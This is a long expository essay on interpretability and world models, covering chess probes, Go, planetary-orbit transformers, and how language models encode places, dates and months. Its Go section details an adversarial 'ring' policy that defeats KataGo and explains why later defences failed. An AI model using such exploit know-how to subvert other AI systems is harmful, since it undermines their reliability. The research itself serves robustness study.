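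A network may encode the right continuation and still play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override the network's look-ahead. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a transformer that can imitate chess players at 11 levels of skill. The researchers trained a new output layer on activations from the highest level only, then applied it to activations from the lowest levels. With the new layer, the network found the best move in 80.0% of positions, up from 14.4%. It had evidently encoded good moves that it rarely played when set to imitate a weak player.

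### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All of these probes test for concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but chess players lack, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started from pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. For each pair, they looked for a direction v in the activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

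v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The idea is that v stands for whatever the preferred line has more of.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will nearly always satisfy a modest number of these inequalities, so Schut and colleagues applied further tests. They strengthened a concept in the activations to see how this affected play, and checked whether another network that lacked the concept could learn it from example positions. To test whether the concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human games, and kept concepts that the activations from human games accounted for less well.

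Four top grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

After studying only example positions and moves, the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions that were new to them. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the grandmasters never saw the activations. The most natural explanation is that the examples contain a pattern that humans can recognise and use, even though they learn very differently from AlphaZero.

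But the experiment was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together the players would then have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player would have improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues also report that they failed to teach one concept.

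A "correct" answer in this experiment was the move AlphaZero would play. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its moves are usually good, but the scores measure how well people learned to predict AlphaZero. If one of its concepts were wrong in some type of position, a good student would learn the mistake too. Researchers have found a mistake of this kind in Go programs.

### Rings of stones in Go

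In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a chain by filling its last liberty. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that an enclosed space inside a group is called an eye, and that a group with two eyes is alive. The opponent cannot fill both, because a stone placed in either would have no liberties. The rules therefore determine whether a group can survive, but working it out usually requires considering many moves.

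KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mostly by self-play and has a network that estimates who will win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacker first makes a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but usually doesn't. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

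The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo when it played without search. KataGo searches by simulating continuations, and "visits" per move measure how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo stronger than any human, the attacker still won 97.3% of games. With ten million visits, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Search helps because KataGo applies the true rules when it simulates a capture, but the network's mistaken confidence still affects which moves the search explores.

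The attacker is a weak player that loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot. People have since used the method against several other top programs.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, so Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked later versions and tried two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information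 from neighbouring points step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
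| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks relied on rings. In the exception, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The defences were partly effective. The new attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits, and training against any fixed attack took little compute. But a slightly different ring brought the weakness back. Humans find these variations almost equally difficult.

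The problem seems to have persisted despite these repairs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such attacks among the known imperfections of self-taught programs.

### How a rule for life can fail on rings

A hypothetical rule shows how a concept can work on ordinary groups of stones but fail on rings. Suppose a network counts a group's eyes by passing numbers from stone to stone. It sends each neighbour of a stone the number of eyes at that stone plus the numbers that arrived from the stone's other neighbours. In a straight chain with one eye, every stone gets a total of one. In a ring with one eye, the count for that eye reaches the far side from both directions, so the total there is two. By this count the ring is alive, although an opponent may be able to capture it.

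According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu suggested that KataGo's network had learned a local method of roughly this type. In a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu argues that treating large rings correctly would take a more complex algorithm and use more of the network's capacity. He estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo would therefore lose fewer than one game in a thousand by misjudging all of them, so fixing the error in training would improve its results very little.

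The vision transformer failed even though it can compare distant stones directly, which is evidence that the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which the opponent makes the same misjudgement and so rarely surrounds a ring. The network's training games would then contain few examples of the consequences.

The conclusion that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes may be too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was closed in one and open in the other. A few groups of activations in layer 26 differed clearly. The network responded to the ring in this case but did not judge the position correctly. A probe might therefore detect rings in the activations of a network that still loses games because of them.

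### The game and the positions met in training

Let R(x) be 1 if a group in position x is alive under the rules and 0 if it is not, and let L(x) be the network's judgement. Training can make

P(L(x) ≠ R(x))

very small when x comes from the games the program plays against itself. A claim that the network has the concept defined by the rules requires L(x) = R(x) for every legal position. KataGo's L matched R well enough to win nearly all its games, but it was a different function. The attacker did not change the rules of Go. It changed which positions came up, so that positions too rare to matter in training decided almost every game. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

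A defender of KataGo can reply that human concepts fail in rare positions too. No player works out every group from the rules, and experts misjudge unusual ones. If one rare type of error meant KataGo had no concept of life, no human would have one either. The comparison is also unfair to KataGo because the attacker practised against a frozen copy that could not learn from its defeats, and nobody can practise against a person under those conditions.

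The reply is right that a concept need not be infallible, but this doesn't explain why the repairs worked so poorly. Tseng and colleagues point out that one can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. The novice can count the ring's liberties and apply the definition of capture, whatever the size of the ring. KataGo's network trained on many examples and still failed on variants. Humans probably have blind spots too, which no one has searched for as thoroughly, but here they can apply the rule, which the network apparently could not do when evaluating whether stones were alive.

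This also limits what a student can safely learn from such a program. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of which player will own each point. This measure is sensible for ordinary games but could be badly misleading if the position contained a large ring of stones.

Chess960 offers a milder test of the same distinction. The pieces move as usual, but those on the back row start in a shuffled order, so familiar patterns are rarer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a grandmaster-level chess transformer for six strategic concepts. Probes of its early layers identified some of them with up to 85% accuracy. When probes fitted to standard chess were tested on Chess960, accuracy fell for all three types of probe.

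The network itself seems to encode these concepts less clearly in unfamiliar positions. If accuracy had dropped only because the probes had adapted to standard positions, fitting them to Chess960 instead should have restored it, but this gave even lower scores for several concepts. The simplest probes still reached 70 to 76%.

In Go, a search can sometimes prove whether a group is alive without trusting a network's judgment. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* search for a solution tree, which contains a successful answer to every reply the opponent could make. This proof holds even if the position is rare. The method is practical only for fairly small problems and requires complete knowledge of the rules.

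## Planetary orbits

Othello, chess and Go have written rules, so researchers can check what they find inside a network against those rules. Astronomers had to work out the rules of planetary motion from observed positions, and several quite different structures fit those positions well.

### An ellipse from two circles

Greek astronomers described a planet's motion by combining circles. The planet travels round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, called the deferent.

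Suppose the deferent has radius 4, the epicycle has radius 1, and both motions have the same constant angular speed but opposite directions. After both have turned through an angle t, the deferent contributes (4 cos t, 4 sin t) and the epicycle (cos t, −sin t). The planet is therefore at

x = 5 cos t, y = 3 sin t

and x²/25 + y²/9 = 1. This is an ellipse with semi-axes (half its length and half its width) of 5 and 3. Any ellipse with semi-axes a and b comes from circles of radius (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2 in the same way.

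Johannes Kepler concluded in the early seventeenth century that planets move on ellipses with the sun at one focus. The foci of this ellipse lie on its long axis, √(25 − 9) = 4 from the centre, so we can put the sun at (4, 0). The two circles then give exactly the right shape but the wrong timing. According to Kepler's second law, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. On the way from (5, 0), the point nearest the sun, to (0, 3), it sweeps out a quarter of the ellipse minus a triangle of area 6:

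15π/4 − 6 ≈ 5.78

The whole ellipse has an area of 15π ≈ 47.12, so this stretch takes 12.3% of the planet's year. With the two circles, it takes 25%.

The two timings imply different forces. Differentiating the two-circle motion twice gives an acceleration of (−x, −y), which points at the centre of the ellipse and grows with distance, like the pull of a spring. Kepler's timing on the same ellipse requires a pull towards the sun that weakens with the square of the distance. We cannot choose between these laws from the curve alone; we also need to know when the planet reached each point.

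In the second century, Ptolemy handled the timing better. He had the planet move on an off-centre circle so that its angular speed looked constant from a third point, later called the equant. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, show why this worked. The empty focus of a Kepler orbit is almost an equant, and for Mars the angular speed seen from there varies by less than 1%. Ptolemy's theory placed Mars within 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width, but Tycho Brahe's observations were accurate to 1 or 2 minutes. When Kepler moved the equant to correct the angles, the distances from the sun came out wrong.

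### Adding more circles

More circles can correct the timing as well. If we write the planet's position as a complex number z = x + iy, a steady circular motion of radius R is Re^(iωt), where ω is its angular speed. A path that repeats after a time T is then a sum of circles:

z(t) = Σ cₙ e^(2πint/T), where cₙ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ z(t) e^(−2πint/T) dt

Here n runs over all the whole numbers, and circles with negative n turn the other way. The size of cₙ is the radius of the nth circle. This is a Fourier series, and *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) points out that it corresponds directly to the Greek scheme. To give our ellipse Kepler's timing, we would move the centre of the deferent 2 units away from the sun and use infinitely many circles, with radii of about 3.31, 1.10, 0.55, 0.54 and so on.

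Very few circles are enough to model the orbits of real planets. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that fairly simple extensions of sixteenth-century models, some with only one or two extra epicycles, could have matched Tycho's observations. In *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, Gallavotti (2008) argues that Kepler did not refute epicycles, because his orbits are sums of infinitely many of them.

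But enough circles can match any continuous periodic path to any desired accuracy. They would fit the path of a planet on a spring, or of one that travelled round a square. A good fit therefore doesn't show which law produced the path, for the same reason the sceptic gave earlier: such maps exist whatever the items are like. *Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022) accepts epicycles as a valid description of an ellipse but prefers the ellipse's own formula because it is shorter and captures more of the physics.

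Epicycle models predicted where planets would be, so they must have contained some truth about the world, mainly the periods of the planets' motions. Anyone who fits circles to past positions and uses them to predict future ones assumes that the motions will keep repeating at the same rates. That assumption is an empirical claim, and it is very nearly correct.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's average distance from the sun. Each bin had its own symbol, so a transformer with 109 million parameters could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

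On new solar systems, the transformer's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Going by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating the last position would score about 0.998. The transformer's squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

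F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, first on our own solar system, with 1% of the true values as examples. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance.

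For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search for formulas was capable of finding the law. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law. The inductive bias probe they used on Othello supported this conclusion, because the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

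The comparison was not quite fair, because the force depends on the planet's mass and only the comparison model was given that mass. A list of positions contains almost no information about the mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit round a much heavier sun. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

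The test on our own solar system avoids the problem. It scales each planet's forces so that the largest is 1, which cancels the masses and leaves a strength of (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the sun. This can be calculated from positions alone, but the transformer still did badly. It also failed when trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the regression returned m₁/eʳ.

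Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025, whose training text covers physics. Each received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, which were not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor too. A model may be able to state Newton's law without applying it to an unlabelled column of numbers.

### A poor map of space

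Replying to this experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the transformer received the positions. The vector for each bin starts out random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the original network's bin vectors and got an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate.

The probe's R² of 0.86 is well above the score of about 0.11 that random vectors of the same length would get, but the map is still rough. The bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, so the typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using the probe, it came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map to measure distances on.

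The argument is plausible but incomplete. The transformer predicts positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so its later layers must recover the positions in some form that a linear probe of the bin vectors misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored non-linearly.

To find out when a good map develops, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With D training symbols and V bins, the quality of the map followed

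1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the amount of data needed but makes the positions coarser.

Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as numbers. The map is then part of the input, so it doesn't count as learned under the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked less well, apparently because the network uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction. Small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space.

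The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. The network then learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size tested.

### Ellipses or forces

The next experiments used a simpler world than the original, with one planet and a fixed sun whose mass M was always the same (GM = 1). Each sequence contained 100 positions, covering about one to nine revolutions.

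Liu and colleagues varied the context length, meaning how many recent positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. If the time h between positions is short, then

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + h²a

where a is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and the last one bends it. A network with a long context can do something else. It can fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along the curve.

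The researchers used linear probes to look for both structures. For the force, they probed its strength and its two components. For the ellipse, they probed the semi-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's nearest point and has a length that depends on how elongated the orbit is. These are the approximate R² scores, using the best layer for each quantity:

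| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the pattern changed gradually from one to the other. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

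These labels oversimplify slightly. An R² of 0.9 is fairly high, so each network also encodes a rougher version of the other structure. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the probes do not show that the networks use what they encode.

The high score for the force also has a less interesting explanation. Rearranging the formula above gives

a ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous)/h²

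If a layer contains the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a weighted sum of them gives the components of the acceleration, however the network made its prediction. But this cannot fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of these positions. The long-context network's predictions are accurate too, yet its score for the force was lower.

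The result for the ellipse could also come from a network that adds circular motions. A probe that recovers a and b can also recover (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, the radii of the deferent and epicycle that trace the same curve. The probe scores for the semi-axes therefore fit such a network about as well as one that represents the orbit as an ellipse. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find out how the network calculates the timing of the planet's motion along the curve.

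### What the design decided

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces both correctly describe the orbit of a single planet. Newton showed in the 1680s that an inverse-square pull towards the sun produces Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time, while Liu and colleagues calculated theirs step by step from the force. Either program could have produced the other's single-planet orbits, so no amount of such data could favour one description over the other. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the context length determined which one the network encoded more precisely.

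The inverse-square law held for every simulated orbit in the original experiment, even though the transformer did not apply it. The transformer's failure is therefore poor evidence about the data. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with his laws of motion built in.

The successes need to be interpreted just as carefully. If researchers had examined only the long-context network, they might have concluded that planetary motion is fundamentally a matter of ellipses, with an R² of 0.998 and the more accurate predictions as evidence. Newton's law is also incomplete, since general relativity explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law does not.

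These results weaken the argument from training in one respect, because two networks succeeded with different structures. A defender can fairly reply that both structures are real, and that neither network learned anything like an alphabetical ring of months. This gives limited support to the view that successful learners represent real structures, because the researchers probed only for quantities that physicists already knew to be relevant.

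### Questions that separate Kepler from Newton

To find out which structure supports more inferences, we have to consider situations in which the two give different predictions. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and the sun's mass suddenly doubles. Someone who continues the old curve will predict the same circle. Newton's law implies that the planet will move into an ellipse whose closest point is at a distance of 1/3 from the sun, and that its year will shrink to about 38% of its former length. If the sun's mass halves instead, the planet will escape along a parabola.

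The short-context network could not be used to answer this question, although it counts as Newtonian. Its training data always had the same solar mass, and at least three positions are needed to estimate the acceleration and so the strength of the pull. Restricting the context to two positions worked partly because the mass never changed. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied between systems, so a network with that restriction would have lacked necessary information.

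Gallavotti describes a similar limit in Greek astronomy. Its methods covered the motions that astronomers could observe, but not a solar system in which Jupiter's orbit was twice as large. Newton's theory covers both, and it also applies to objects that are not in orbit, such as a falling stone. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so by the inverse-square law its acceleration should be about 1/3,600 of the stone's, which matches observation.

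A third body separates the two descriptions even without a change of mass. Kepler's laws are exact only if the planets do not pull on one another. With Newton's law, we add the pull of each body:

a = −GM r/|r|³ + Gm(s − r)/|s − r|³

where r is the planet's position relative to a fixed sun, and s and m are the position and mass of the other planet. The second term is usually tiny. Even at its closest, Jupiter pulls on the earth with only about 1/18,000 of the sun's force. But in 1846, astronomers used such small effects on the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

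Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pulls on each other out of their main simulation because they were so small. This also removed the observations that would have favoured Newton's law over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs a mechanism like Newton's to make reliable predictions far outside its training data, but they did not test this with a second planet. Their network was trained on only one pull at a time, so its training did not require it to learn that pulls add together.

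## City coordinates and calendar months in language models

The networks in the earlier cases learned from moves and positions that followed exact rules, but whatever a large language model encodes about places and dates comes secondhand, from text that people wrote.

### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Meta's Llama-2 language models. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places worldwide, and the names and years of death of 37,539 historical figures. They also used lists of places in the United States and New York City, works of entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They gave the model each name, recorded the activations at the end of the name, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. They then tested the probe on names they had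 not used to fit it.

For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death, and only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. A probe with a hidden layer did little better than the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and have "basic ingredients of a world model". They added that such a map is not yet a model of how the world changes.

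They also raised an objection to their own result. If the activations record only which country a place is in, a linear probe could still give each country a weight equal to its average latitude, and would then put every French town at that latitude for France. The probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates it was trained on, and the model would have supplied only the country of each place.

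Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by withholding one country at a time while fitting the probe. They scored each place by the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, so random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was withheld. The probe tended to put withheld countries in the right direction from the others, but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model encodes location itself, since it could also have features for groups of countries.

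### Static word vectors as a control

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". No network processes the sentence, so static vectors are a fairly pure example of the statistics that Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted with a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated their analysis with three standard sets of static word vectors, using the same names and the same kind of probe. For names of more than one word, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, reached about 0.88 and 0.78.

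Averaged word vectors contain some geographic information. Barenholtz checked which words' vectors were most similar to those of places further east, west or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to the names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but a probe can combine many such associations to estimate location.

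Averaging also loses information about which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried a second type of static vector, with one vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people. The comparison below covers only those, which are easier for every method:

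| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Word vectors (fastText) | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on places and come close to Llama-2-7B's on years of death. But Pythia's median error on places is about half that of the entity vectors. The two have the same R² on places only because Pythia also makes some very large errors, which R² penalises heavily. Judging whether a model contains a usable map therefore requires both measures.

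The control also works outside geography. Other researchers had found that, in each of 25 language models, a direction in the activations separates descriptions of painful situations from similar sentences without pain. Given a random sentence of each kind, this direction ranks the painful one higher 91 to 100% of the time. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors do so 85 to 88% of the time.

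### Sorting by country and by century

Barenholtz also asked what explains the language models' higher scores. A predictor that is given only a place's true country, and always outputs that country's average coordinates, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. For years of death, a predictor given only the century scores 1.00 after rounding. An R² of 0.9 is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country.

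The next test was whether the probes order places correctly within a country. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, Llama-2's correlation for years of death was only 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from identifying the right country or century. Word associations work well for this, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

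The result for centuries is weaker evidence than it looks, because any timeline with errors of this size would produce it. Suppose the activations contained each person's true year of death plus a random error. If w is the share of the total variation that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

√(w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²))

For Llama-2's dates, w is 0.004 and R² is 0.78, which gives a correlation of 0.12, the same as the measured value. A blurred timeline would therefore produce a correlation this low, so the result does not favour sorting by century. For places, w is 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. A blurred map with Llama-2's R² of 0.88 would give correlations of about 0.48 and 0.42, well above the measured 0.35 and 0.23, so Barenholtz's explanation fits the place results better.

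But Llama-2 encodes more about a place than its country. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what was left. The overall R² necessarily fell to almost zero, because so little of the variation lies within countries. Yet the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had captured little of the information about location within countries because it was fitted mainly to the large differences between them. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 remained.

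### Withheld continents

A real map should also help a probe place regions absent from its training data. Barenholtz withheld each of five continents in turn, and R² was negative for every representation, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2-7B, it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With whole periods of history withheld, R² was again negative for the static vectors, but reached 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2.

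For longitude, this test is too strict to rule out a map. Imagine a model that stores each place's longitude λ perfectly, as a point (cos λ, sin λ) on a circle. If we fit a linear probe to places spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees east, the best fit is

predicted longitude = 90° − 73° × cos λ

A place at 100 degrees west then gets a prediction of about 103 degrees east, on the wrong side of the globe. Llama-2's median error for the longitude of withheld American places was 152 degrees. A linear probe would make errors at least that large even with perfect information, because its training places contain no information about how longitude continues round the circle.

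That explanation does not work for latitude, which does not wrap round. When a linear probe on Llama-2 was fitted without data from Europe, its latitude predictions for Europe were off by a median of 34 degrees, about the distance from Paris to the southern Sahara. If the model has a map, a linear probe fitted to the rest of the world cannot recover Europe's position from it.

Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding, even for new names, cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. This leaves open whether language models have internal models of the world. Barenholtz points out that the entity vectors had two advantages, since they came with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the names. But averaging ignores word order, so the static vectors probably understate what word associations can do. The largest transformer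 in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may do better on withheld regions. The comparison also does not cover interventions.

### Why the months form a circle

Static vectors are simple enough that we can calculate their geometry from the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for the ring in which language models arrange the months.

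Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in a body of text, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. The researchers collect these in a table M with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that common methods for computing word vectors approximately reproduce this table. These methods set the vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives a number close to Mᵢⱼ.

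Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the number of steps d between them, so that we can write it as C(d). January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and so do December and January. The 12 × 12 table is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

The eigenvectors of a table are the lists of numbers that it merely rescales when it multiplies them, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. For a circulant table, the eigenvectors are waves. To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and take a wave that completes k cycles in a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) in month j. Multiplying it by row i of the table gives

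Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12), for d from 0 to 11

We can expand each cosine into cos(2πki/12) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) sin(2πkd/12). Going d months forward or d months back gives the same value of C, so the sine terms cancel in pairs. What remains is the original wave times a constant:

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine wave with k cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, apart from the constant one (k = 0) and the one that alternates from month to month (k = 6).

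As an example, let the entries halve with each month of separation, so that C is 1 for a month with itself, 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The eigenvalues are:

| Cycles per year (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The constant wave is the same for every month, so it drops out when we subtract the average vector. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the pair with one cycle per year. The best two-dimensional picture of the months therefore places month j at

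√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

This is a circle of radius 0.575, with the months in calendar order and 30 degrees apart. It accounts for only about 44% of the variation among the months. The next pair of waves completes two cycles a year, and in three dimensions it bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. Researchers had already seen this saddle in language models.

The waves follow from the symmetry alone, but the circle in calendar order also requires that months occur together less often the further apart they are. If all pairs of different months occurred together equally often, every wave except the constant one would have the same eigenvalue, and no circle would stand out.

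Real text comes close to meeting both conditions. Storan, Tolias and Miolane measured the table for the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, October 2026). The averages for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among the table's entries. In the resulting vectors, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the circle, compared with the predicted 30.

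The proof applies to word vectors, and Karkada and colleagues found that it also describes Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, quite well. But some of the model's geometry comes from how it splits text. Gemma 2 splits years into single digits, and it has similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935. For the American states, the direction with the most variation separates names that the model splits in two, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this direction out of their comparison with a map.

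### Cutting the links between the months

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur together. They set the table entry for every pair of months to zero, the value expected by chance. (The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table, not the text.) When they recomputed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

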